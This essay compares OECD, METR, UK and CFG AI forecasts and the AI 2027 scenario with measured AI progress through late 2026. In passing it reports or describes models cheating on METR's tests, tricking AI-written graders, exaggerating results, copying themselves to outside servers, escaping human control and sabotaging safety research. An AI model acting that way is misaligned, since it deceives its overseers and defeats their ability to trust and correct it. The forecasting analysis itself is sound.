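After rounding, the formulas reproduce the OECD's software figures, but the days and months are clock time. The OECD counts a month as 43,830 minutes, including nights and weekends, whereas METR measures tasks by the time people spend working on them. Someone with a 40-hour week works about 174 hours a month, so the OECD's "month" is more than four months of work. Its 24 days amount to about three and a half months of work, although the OECD says AI could do tasks of roughly a month under continued progress. By the OECD's own formula, the horizon would reach one working month in mid-2029, a year before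 the date it was describing.

The paper also gives two figures for GPT-5's horizon, 137 minutes in the annex's main table and 217 minutes in the text. METR puts it at about two hours and 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes, so the larger number probably comes from reading "2:17" as 217. The mistake didn't affect the projections, which would have reached 39 days instead of 24 after eight doublings from 217 minutes.

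The choice of 10% matters far more, and the OECD calls it relatively arbitrary. If each doubling took 30% less time than the one before, the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3% it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037. These dates all fit a threshold of about 20 doublings, which would lengthen the task from 137 minutes to more than 270 years. A task that long has no clear meaning, and the OECD sensibly doesn't report task lengths beyond one month, where it assumes the measure stops being useful.

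The annex covers seven kinds of task, including software. Their starting horizons range from 1.8 minutes for using a computer by sight to 741 minutes for answering scientific questions, and their doubling times range from 2.5 months for the scientific questions to 20 months for driving. Under the annex's formulas, a self-driving system would go about 11 hours without human intervention in June 2030 if progress continued and about 13 if it accelerated. Driving would therefore be a poor guide to which trajectory was under way, because its horizon would double only about three times before 2030 on either one.

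### METR's readings since October 2025

METR's measurements passed the stall ceiling of 4.6 hours before the OECD published its paper. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the five-hour model in Cotra's comparison, was added to METR's chart in December 2025, but it was so slightly above the ceiling that the difference could have been measurement error. Claude Opus 4.6, the 12-hour model, followed in February 2026, and even the lower end of its confidence interval was above the ceiling.

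The February reading was also above the other three trajectories. The first doubling takes seven months on all four, so they all reach a horizon of 274 minutes seven months after the start. For February 2026 they all give about three and a half hours, and even the accelerating trajectory doesn't reach 12 hours until early 2027. Because the trajectories diverge so slowly at first, a result in this period could only have shown that their shared starting point or doubling time was wrong, not whether progress was continuing or slowing.

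The test changed between the two readings. The tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains, and models were increasingly able to complete them. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a version with 228 tasks instead of 170, and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also changed the software that runs the tests. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. The new version alone is therefore unlikely to explain a rise from about two hours to 12.

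The change had more effect on the estimated trend. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the new figures showed horizons growing about tenfold a year, which means doubling every 3.6 months, compared with roughly threefold a year before 2024. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its statistical method that had affected its measurements.

Kinniment and colleagues published the newest results on 20 November 2026, after METR had added tasks far longer than those in the earlier test. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months.

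The table compares these readings with the OECD's software trajectories, in hours. It takes a working week as 40 hours.

| Date | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | METR's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | about 3.5 | about 3.5 | about 3.5 | about 3.5 | about 12 |
| November 2026 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 8.8 | about 40 |

Starting the count with GPT-5 in August 2025 doesn't close the gap, because the accelerating trajectory still gives only about 11 hours for November 2026. Reaching a working week would take slightly more than four doublings from GPT-5's horizon, and the trajectory has only a little more than two by then.

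This doesn't confirm the OECD's account of acceleration, which was expected to come from a mixture of continued growth, new inventions and AI's help with research. A high reading doesn't distinguish between these, and a constant doubling time of 3.6 months would also produce readings far above all four trajectories. The main error was probably using a seven-month doubling time, which is an average over the whole period since 2019. Greenblatt's estimate of about 135 days for 2025 had appeared that August, two months before the OECD's cut-off. With 135 days, "continued progress" would have given about 17 hours for November 2026, closer to METR's reading but still less than half of it.

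The OECD had reasons to prefer the longer trend. A few models released within one year can make a trend look faster than it is, and a five-year forecast should not follow every short-term change. But starting from the same 137-minute horizon, a 135-day doubling time gives a horizon in June 2030 about 25 times as long as a seven-month doubling time does. A forecast that progress will continue therefore needs to specify the rate.

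### Why long tasks are hard to measure

The exact readings are less certain than the direction. The 2026 test had few long tasks, and the best models soon solved most of them. Cotra counted 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Its confidence interval was so wide because, when a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, there is little data to show where its success rate falls to 50%.

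In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate, because someone has to be paid for days of work to produce one timing. For many of the longest tasks, researchers estimate the time instead.

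Cheating caused an even larger problem the following month. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes got a passing score by cheating. Metavert gives three results, depending on how METR scored those attempts: about 11.3 hours if it counted them as failures, about 71 if it left them out, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, while the OECD's four trajectories differed by less than a factor of two even in November.

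Some other doubts about the measure affect the comparison less. ErnestScribbler found that taking people's failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. That would raise both GPT-5's starting figure and the later ones, so the models would remain well above the trajectories. Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI. This can't explain the rapid growth after GPT-5, because GPT-5's horizon was already longer than 30 minutes.

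The new tasks in METR's November update should help with the ceiling, but Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates, which brings back the problem of timing. If the researchers overestimated how long people need, the models' horizons would also be too long. The error might also grow with task length, which would distort the doubling time too.

A time horizon can also understate what AI can do on unusually well-defined projects. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer), which would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' time horizons alone would have suggested.

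### What a later stall would look like

METR's measurements rule out a stall that began soon after October 2025, at least for well-specified software tasks, because the best models have far exceeded the stalled trajectory's ceiling on two versions of the test. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are also evidence against a stall, since AI on the stalled trajectory can do only some university-level mathematics. The slowing trajectory looks wrong for this period too. On that trajectory, AI reasons at the level of a researcher in mathematics and science by 2030, but AI had already reached that level in at least parts of mathematics by 2026.

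Progress could still stall in 2027 or later. Hobbs and colleagues allow for this, giving the example of rapid progress to 2027 followed by a plateau. Past growth can't rule out a stall, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting such a curve to its data, since small differences in the early readings would lead to wildly different estimates of where growth ends.

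A late stall would also produce a different 2030 from the one the OECD describes. If the horizon grew fast and then stopped at 40 hours, it would end not far below the 58 hours of the slowing trajectory. If it instead kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would pass 58 hours about two months after reaching 40. Governments that plan only for the level of ability in 2030 might treat the stall and the slowing trajectory as the same. But the two are very different for governments that have to decide when to act, because in a stall almost all the change comes by early 2027.

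An observer could recognise a plateau sooner if growth had been fast, provided that the test contains tasks long enough for the models to fail. The upper end of Opus 4.6's interval was 5.5 times its central estimate. With an interval that wide, a flat horizon would become clearly inconsistent with a 3.6-month doubling time after about nine months, and with a seven-month doubling time after about 17 months.

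A few months without a higher reading on METR's chart could be a false alarm, because METR may not have measured the best model. METR warns that the chart is not a complete list of the most capable models. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and in mid-2026 METR had not published a horizon for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Progress may also be slower in work that the time horizon doesn't cover. Naam found that OpenAI's horizon on its own internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One round of tests can't show whether the models are improving slowly or started from a low level. To place this kind of work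 on one of the OECD's trajectories, researchers would have to give the same tasks to successive models and have people judge the results.

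## British and European scenario sets built from several uncertainties

The OECD's four trajectories differ mainly in how fast AI capabilities grow. The UK Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) also varied who controls AI, how safe it is and how widely people use it. Two scenarios in these sets can have equally capable AI but very different living conditions, so tracking capability alone may not show which one is emerging.

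### How the British office built its first set

The Government Office for Science prepared its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) in 2023, for that November's AI Safety Summit. More than 70 experts contributed. The office began with 27 uncertain factors, such as access to data and the level of conflict in the world. It grouped them into five critical uncertainties that it judged both very important and very uncertain: AI's capability, who owns AI and can access it, its safety, how much people use it, and global cooperation.

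For each of the five uncertainties, the office described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, the low extreme was AI that only responds to requests under human oversight, and the high extreme was an early AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself. Choosing one extreme for each uncertainty gives 2^5 = 32 combinations.

To reduce the 32 combinations, the office used morphological analysis, a method for finding which combinations of several variables make sense together. Analysts compare the outcomes two at a time and look for pairs that could not plausibly occur in the same future. With five uncertainties, each such pair rules out the eight combinations that contain it, because the other three uncertainties can still vary (2^3 = 8). These checks left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

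The experts voted for a varied set of scenarios, so a scenario's inclusion doesn't mean they expected it to happen. The office admitted that allowing only two outcomes per uncertainty was unrealistic. It restored some detail at the end by scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. It also left out any new action by the UK government, and any mostly benign future, so that officials would have difficult conditions to test their policies against.

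### What changed in 2026

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a revised scenario set with six critical uncertainties. It separated job losses from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. It also moved limits on compute and data from ownership to capability, which they affect more directly.

The five new scenarios follow three capability trajectories. If progress slows, AI in 2030 outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. If progress accelerates, AI outperforms experts at nearly all of them. In the table, a score of 5 means the safest outcome for security, but for jobs it means that AI replaces large numbers of workers.

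| Scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Progress | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
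| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

An annex lists the reasons for the changes. Slow Burn replaced AI Disappoints because the office no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. (The annex gives Slow Burn's new access score as 2, but the scenario itself has 3.) Open Frontier dropped from 3 to 1 on capability, which changed the scenario from continued progress to a slowdown. Transformation Economy rose from 3 to 5 on adoption, since AI can't displace workers on a large scale unless many firms use it. Augmented Growth is new and adds a future in which people keep control of most tasks and many new jobs appear.

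The largest change was in Take-Off, where safety fell from 4 to 1. The office had merged two of the 2023 scenarios, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge and Unpredictable Advanced AI, because they overlapped.

This merger removed the combination of high capability and low use, which now looks important. Unpredictable Advanced AI had the highest capability score but scored only 2 for use. In the 2026 set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more scores at least 4 for adoption. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption, for instance if legal and organisational obstacles persisted. The UK was already partly in this situation in 2026. AI surpassed experts in some fields, but the office reports that only about a quarter of firms used it, and that in those firms fewer than a third of employees did.

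The scores in the two sets aren't directly comparable, because the office also redefined the ends of the scales. In 2023, a 1 on capability meant AI that only responds to requests. By 2026, AI agents could do more than that, and a 1 now means systems substantially more capable than those available when the office published the revision.

### Two slowdowns that look the same on a capability test

Slow Burn and Open Frontier differ in almost everything except AI's abilities, which the office describes in almost the same words. In both scenarios, AI writes nearly all code and does well-defined work as well as a competent human assistant. It contributes to scientific advances, but has trouble producing new insights, completing open-ended tasks and retaining skills it learns after release.

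| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Why progress slows after 2028 | Scarce compute, limits of current designs, too little good data on specialised work | Conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce |
| Who leads | The US, narrowly | Many companies and countries, with Chinese systems the default outside the US and Europe |
| Security | Defenders mostly keep up with attackers | Attackers are usually ahead, and some AI systems escape human control |
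| Use | Spreads like electricity in the early 20th century, with tight limits on what AI may do alone | Spreads like the internet in the early 21st century, often with considerable autonomy |
| Jobs | Losses mostly in junior roles, or just less hiring | Layoffs of junior staff and some middle managers in the most exposed industries |

A benchmark score or a time horizon would be about the same in both scenarios, so its likelihood ratio between them would be close to 1. A stock market fall wouldn't distinguish them either, because both scenarios include one in 2028. The events before the fall might be more informative. In Open Frontier, businesses first switch to cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the value of the leading AI companies then declines.

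Chip deliveries would be a better indicator. A sudden drop in supplies from East Asia would point towards Open Frontier, since Taiwan makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips. If deliveries held up but larger training runs brought shrinking gains, that would point towards Slow Burn.

An observer could also track which AI models businesses use. In Slow Burn, few businesses host their own models, while in Open Frontier, open-weight models are good enough for most purposes and much of the economy builds on them. The capability gap between open and closed models is a weaker sign because it narrows in both scenarios.

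Another useful indicator is how much agents can do without asking permission. The UK's AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to outside tools, and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. In finance, it found that new interfaces from December 2024 to July 2025 increasingly let agents transfer assets or make trades, whereas earlier ones mostly let them read and analyse data. If this trend continued after capability had levelled off, it would be evidence for Open Frontier. Before then, the trend is ambiguous, because agents also gain autonomy in the scenarios with faster progress.

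The dates in both slowdowns are hard to reconcile with recent measurements. On this trajectory, AI in 2030 can complete checkable tasks that would take an experienced person days, but METR had already measured a time horizon of about a working week in November 2026. Even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach around 150 hours, or almost a month of work, by the end of 2027, and the office has progress slowing only after 2028. For software, the slowdown would therefore have to come earlier than the office describes. The office warns that METR's measure is weak evidence about messier work, and the limits it describes for 2030 are still plausible for such open-ended tasks.

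### The European set

CFG used a larger version of the same method. It reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether powerful open-weight models are publicly available and whether the US and China have both launched huge state-backed AI projects. These have 2^9 = 512 possible sets of answers, some of which CFG discarded. For example, it judged that the US and China would not start an AI arms race unless AI could automate much of AI research, which alone rules out 128 of the 512. CFG grouped the rest into about ten stories, then revised them with a panel of 20 experts and to reflect events up to April 2025.

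CFG excluded some futures for reasons unrelated to likelihood. It thought open-weight models might become very powerful without large-scale misuse, but left this future out because futures with misuse mattered more for policy. A future's absence from the set therefore doesn't mean it is improbable.

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios, each with two endings. Progress is gradual in Plateau and Big AI and fast in the other three. In Big AI, a few American companies come to dominate. In Diplomacy, an AI agent copies itself to outside servers and starts running scams, which shocks governments into cooperating. In Arms Race, the US and China move their best systems into secret state projects. In Take-off, AI improves itself until people can no longer follow what it's doing.

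In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) map the scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and how concentrated development is. They say neither axis is precisely defined and the positions are approximate. CFG had built the scenarios from nine factors, so measuring speed and concentration alone isn't enough to assign a future to one of them.

### Plateau and Take-off, step by step

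The Plateau scenario begins in mid-2025 with reasoning models that are very good at coding and mathematics but still make basic mistakes about the physical world. AI companies start to run short of training data, and attempts to make up for it with synthetic data are expensive and ineffective. Investors hear about the problem, and money for large data centres becomes harder to find. Training runs keep growing until mid-2026 only because companies had paid for the data centres before the downturn.

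In one scenario, most AI chips are now used for reinforcement learning. Each subject needs its own automatic checker, so companies have coding agents write the checkers. The models learn to trick the checkers instead of mastering the tasks, and checkers written by AI are often the easiest to trick. The models therefore improve in narrow areas, but their abilities don't spread to others. By late 2026 progress has slowed further, and developers turn to smaller models that run on phones and laptops.

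In the Plateau scenario, the leading company makes one last attempt at a better model in early 2027, using five times as much compute as any public model has used. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, and AI share prices collapse. In the other, the attempt succeeds and the plateau ends. A rival releases a comparable open-weight model four months later, and by December 2027 outsiders have removed its protections against misuse, which sets off a wave of automated hacking.

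Take-off begins with the same shortage of good text, but companies get around it by training new models on the reasoning of older ones and paying office workers to record how they do their jobs. They also have AI models grade each other's work against written criteria, which improves the models in areas without clear right answers, such as writing. In February 2026, new agents are much better at software engineering. By the middle of the year, AI has doubled the pace of work on algorithms, but overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast because experiments still need scarce compute. The pace of research triples during 2027, and by the summer of 2028 two companies, one American and one Chinese, have automated nearly all of it.

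Models trick their graders in both Plateau and Take-off, so this behavior is not a sign of Plateau. In Take-off, agents exaggerate their results and AI graders reward them for it, but progress continues anyway. The two scenarios differ in whether training on gradable tasks makes models better at other kinds of work.

CFG also gave numbers for two possible indicators. One is the compute used in the largest training run, which at first grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. After a year the two scenarios differ by only 40%, far too little to be useful when companies seldom publish the figures. The other is RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research, on which a strong reference solution scores 1. The best score in 2024 was 0.75, and CFG expected it to rise by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 a year with gradual progress and 0.2 to 0.25 with fast progress. These paths would be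 clearly distinct within two or three years, though CFG expected the test to stop being informative at about 1.7.

### The dated statements against events

Both stories include enough dates for readers to check their accuracy, and the table compares some of their statements about 2025 and 2026 with what had happened by December 2026.

| Scenario and date | Statement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
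| Plateau, by early 2026 | Money for huge data centres becomes harder to secure | Outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% in 2025 |
| Plateau, end of 2025 | A European company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders | In June 2026 the British office still named only American and Chinese companies as leaders |
| Plateau, mid-2026 | Coding agents are routine in software teams | Broadly true |
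| Plateau, late 2026 | Progress has slowed further | METR's time horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months |
| Take-off, end of 2025 | Chinese open models are a few months behind | Open-weight models matched closed ones after about three months |
| Take-off, end of 2025 | Capable agents are in widespread use | True in software, but not in most other work |
| Take-off, February 2026 | New agents make a large jump in software engineering | Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours that month |
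| Take-off, mid-2026 | Overall AI progress is 1.5 times as fast | Forecasters inferred a factor of 1.7 for Anthropic in November |

Of these indicators, investment counts most against Plateau, because the scenario requires shortages of both funding and training data to stop companies from training larger models. The Government Office for Science reports that the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. The spread of coding agents is little evidence for Plateau, because it also happens in Take-off.

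Models have cheated, as they do in the Plateau scenario. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that its time horizon was almost meaningless. But cheating didn't stop the gains on checkable tasks. The scenario also includes doubts about progress on other tasks, and these remain unresolved.

Take-off did better, particularly on the speed of research. Its figure of 1.5 is close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimate, though that estimate was for a single company and had a wide range. February's jump was smaller than the one in the story, where agents solve in one attempt what used to take a team of engineers days. CFG was also too optimistic about how quickly agents would spread beyond software.

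These results favour fast progress in general more than Take-off in particular. In Arms Race, too, a leading company has a model by late 2026 that finds unknown flaws in widely used software, and Claude Mythos was remarkably good at this in the spring. The results also provide little evidence about the later parts of Take-off. A threefold speed-up in 2027 would be a much harder test, and AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals would be a separate development that doesn't follow from fast progress alone.

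### Can such scenarios be wrong?

The British office's and CFG's forecasts are hard to prove wrong because they cover many outcomes without giving probabilities. The British office expects a mixture of its scenarios, and it could point to Slow Burn if AI stalled or Take-Off if progress accelerated sharply. CFG's ten endings give it even more chances to be partly right.

This is a fair criticism of each set as a whole, but individual statements can fail, as Plateau's account of investment did. One in the 2023 British set also failed. The AI Disappoints scenario had the lowest capability score, but agents had passed the description attached to that score well before 2030. The office then rewrote the scenario and redefined the scale. Its annex explains the new scores but doesn't list which old statements were wrong.

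Both organisations also judge likelihood without giving numbers. The British office discarded 19 of its 32 combinations, many because they seemed implausible. The Centre for Future Generations calls futures without disruption unlikely. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete to build the best AI, but the British office's key findings include a forecast that a few large companies will probably continue to dominate the field towards 2030.

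The scenarios are meant to stress-test policies rather than predict events. Checking whether a bridge would survive a severe flood is useful even if the flood never comes. The British scenarios also deliberately leave out UK policy, so if one doesn't come true, the reason may be that a policy worked. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided that policymakers would learn more by thinking through each future and the decisions that could lead to it.

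This reply is reasonable, but a stress test is still inadequate if it omits conditions that would expose a bad plan. The lack of a British scenario with very capable AI and low adoption is therefore a real weakness, because a plan could depend on productivity gains that arrive years after the technology does.

Choosing which scenarios to use also involves judging how likely they are. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care assumed high capability when it adapted the 2026 set. It tested its strategies against Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about what each would mean for patients and staff. The department reasoned that advanced AI would exist regardless, and that the question was how the health system would use it. But a strategy that relies on AI doing most remote work could work in all three scenarios and fail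 in Slow Burn. Leaving out the slowdown scenarios makes sense only if they are improbable or would pose no problem for health policy.

The Government Office for Science also advises policy teams to ask how they would know which future they were moving towards, and what they would have to measure. Stress-testing can't answer these questions, but likelihood ratios could help, and the office could estimate them without giving any scenario a probability. For instance, it might estimate that layoffs of middle managers in finance by 2029 are three times as likely in Open Frontier as in Slow Burn.

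## AI 2027: one detailed scenario used as a measure of pace

A single dated story is easier to check than a set of contrasting scenarios because it commits the writer to one course of events. Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that followed from it, and continued this way to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story, and he challenged anyone who later held this against him to show an equally detailed but more accurate story that they had written in 2021.

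Collier (2026) reviewed the essay with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and both thought it had held up better than expected. In the story, AI companies in 2025 get better answers by letting models work for longer instead of making them bigger, and AI assistants become useful for serious work in 2026. But Kokotajlo wrongly expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, and AI propaganda to help split the internet into rival territories, each with its own censorship. He thinks he was too optimistic about the factories, but the essay has too few numbers to show by how much.

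### From coding agents to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) contains many more numbers. It was published in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. Each model helps build the next, and a "progress multiplier" measures how much it helps. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

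| Date in the story | Model | Ability | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems very quickly, but fails at simple long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches the best people at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Does any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply | 4 |
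| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Does most of the research, with a few people still adding value | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Each copy is better at AI research than any person | 50 |

The multiplier rises much more slowly than the amount of work AI does. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast, because experiments still take time and compute, and extra coding brings diminishing returns. Overall AI progress speeds up even less. "AI 2027" attributes about half of ordinary progress to algorithms and half to compute, which keeps growing at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 times as fast, which the scenario gives as "about 5x".

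The scenario depends heavily on AI progressing from coding to research judgement, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. Judgement is hard to train, but once Agent-3 writes all the code, OpenBrain can quickly build practice environments in which thousands of copies work together on research problems. Agent-3 also finds ways for AI to learn more efficiently, which leads to Agent-4. By December 2027, AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, which is how AI 2027 defines superintelligence.

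In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. China, which stole Agent-2 in February, is only two months behind. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings.

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs its successor to serve its own goals. AI-run factories multiply in 2028 and 2029, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. OpenBrain then switches to a model that reasons in readable English, so that people can notice if it is plotting. This model speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the US government gives the company its American rivals' compute.

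Eli Lifland explained why the scenario has two endings in an interview with Filan, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The authors wanted to show which decisions separated success from failure, and they worried that a single ending would make them look too confident. They also tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than a few months, but they couldn't make the international politics believable.

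AI 2027 is named for the year its authors considered most likely, not their median forecast. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's for a superhuman coder like Agent-3 was 2030. They also thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. They therefore expected real progress to be somewhat slower than in the story.

### Measuring the pace

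AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, describes a four-step method in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Forecasters write a detailed path with dates, then wait. If events roughly follow the path, they estimate how fast the real world is moving along it, then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match. The estimated speed is called the pace multiplier, which is 1 if events are on schedule and 0.5 if they are moving half as fast.

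In February 2026, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at about 0.65. The table shows some of the predictions it checked.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
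| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The scenario's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems that Kwa and colleagues also used. It predicted a 13-point rise from the previous best score of 72%, but the best score rose only 2.5 points. Respondents to a separate survey were also too optimistic, predicting a best score of 88% by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 81%.

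The scenario's other descriptions of 2025 were mostly accurate. AI agents that could shop or book travel appeared but attracted few users, while coding agents spread quickly among programmers. Some of these predictions were easy, and the AI Futures Project admits that its description of how companies train models was already true when it published the scenario.

The lowest figure was 0.17, for how much AI speeds up research on algorithms. Most of the gap between that and 1, the predicted pace, came from a mistake about the starting point, as Kokotajlo explained in comments on an essay in Second Thoughts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasters expect a speed-up to rise from 1.20 to 1.40, and later learn that it rose from 1.03 to 1.23. It grew by the 0.20 they predicted, but it ended only 0.03 above their original starting point, so the pace is calculated as 0.03 divided by 0.20,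 or 0.15.

### Rescaling the rest of the story

In the story, take-off runs through 2027, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. Counting from April 2025, it begins after about 20 months and ends after about 32. At a pace of 0.65, these become:

20 / 0.65 ≈ 31 months, or November 2027

32 / 0.65 ≈ 49 months, or May 2029

The AI Futures Project also expected training compute and companies' research staff to grow more slowly, which would further delay progress before any help from AI. With this second adjustment, its quantitative model put take-off between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

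Dividing both dates by the same number is convenient but hard to justify. AI 2027 bases its predictions for 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores, but its predictions for 2027 depend on how much AI speeds up its own development. Slow progress in 2025 is evidence about the trends, but only weak evidence about that speed-up. The calculation still stretches take-off from 12 months to about 18.

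The forecasters treated the rescaled dates as one piece of evidence among several. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, followed by a take-off of about one year, while Lifland's was in the early 2030s, followed by a take-off of about two years. Two months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

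### How the choice of measure changes the grade

The 0.65 figure averages over categories of prediction, such as compute, revenue and benchmark scores. The 15 individual predictions have a higher mean (0.75) and median (0.84) because seven of them concern compute, which mostly grew on schedule. The AI Futures Project prefers the category average because it is much more uncertain about how capable AI will be with a given amount of compute than about how much compute there will be. That is a good reason, but the choice moves the end of take-off by at least six months.

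| Pace | Source of the figure | Take-off begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest of the category averages | February 2028 | November 2029 |
| 0.65 | Headline figure | November 2027 | May 2029 |
| 0.75 | Mean of the individual predictions | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median of the individual predictions | April 2027 | June 2028 |
| 1.04 | 80% time horizon, against the corrected curve | November 2026 | November 2027 |

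These dates come from the simple division, without the second adjustment for slower growth in compute and staff.

The result in the last row depends on which forecast curve METR's measurements are compared with. *AI 2027* originally included a graph of how the 80% time horizon for coding would grow, but the curve contained an error. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced it with a curve that its April 2025 model had actually produced. METR's measurements were rising at 1.04 times the pace of the corrected curve but only 0.66 times the pace of the original. The corrected curve is better for judging the model, and the original is better for judging the forecast as published. The AI Futures Project reports both results and says its newer model would have given one somewhere in between.

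Even with a benchmark, the measured pace depends on which scores the grader accepts. *Checking in on AI-2027* (October 2025) concluded that the scenario was only about a month late. It used a SWE-bench Verified score of 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, obtained by making several attempts at each problem and having another model choose among them. One reader objected that this method could cost more than paying a person and might not work on other software. The reader also calculated that, even with the 82% score, progress had been a third slower than predicted, at 12 points in six months instead of 15 in five.

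### The figures due at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project named several figures for checking whether the world was still keeping pace with the scenario at the end of 2026, including annualised revenue of $55 billion for the leading company. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in that quarter, or $68 billion a year. Revenue had grown by about 47% from the previous quarter, so it probably passed the $55 billion rate around the middle of 2026, roughly half a year early. The growth rates Fortune gives imply revenue of about $33 billion for the first three quarters, compared with $35 billion in all of 2026 for OpenBrain, the scenario's leading company.

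Kokotajlo considers revenue good evidence because it relates fairly directly to what AI can do in the real world. Newman replied that AI companies' revenue was extraordinary for such a young technology, but lower than models' benchmark scores would suggest. The two views are compatible because customers find AI worth paying for, but companies may still have trouble using it for much of their work.

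The second figure was a valuation of $2.5 trillion. At the February grading, valuations had grown at 0.44 times the predicted pace, but by spring Lifland thought they were close to the $1 trillion the scenario gave for April 2026. Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $900 billion. To reach $2.5 trillion by December, the leading company's value would have had to multiply by about 2.5 in eight months. Lifland later read the scenario's December figure as $3 trillion, so the target is uncertain.

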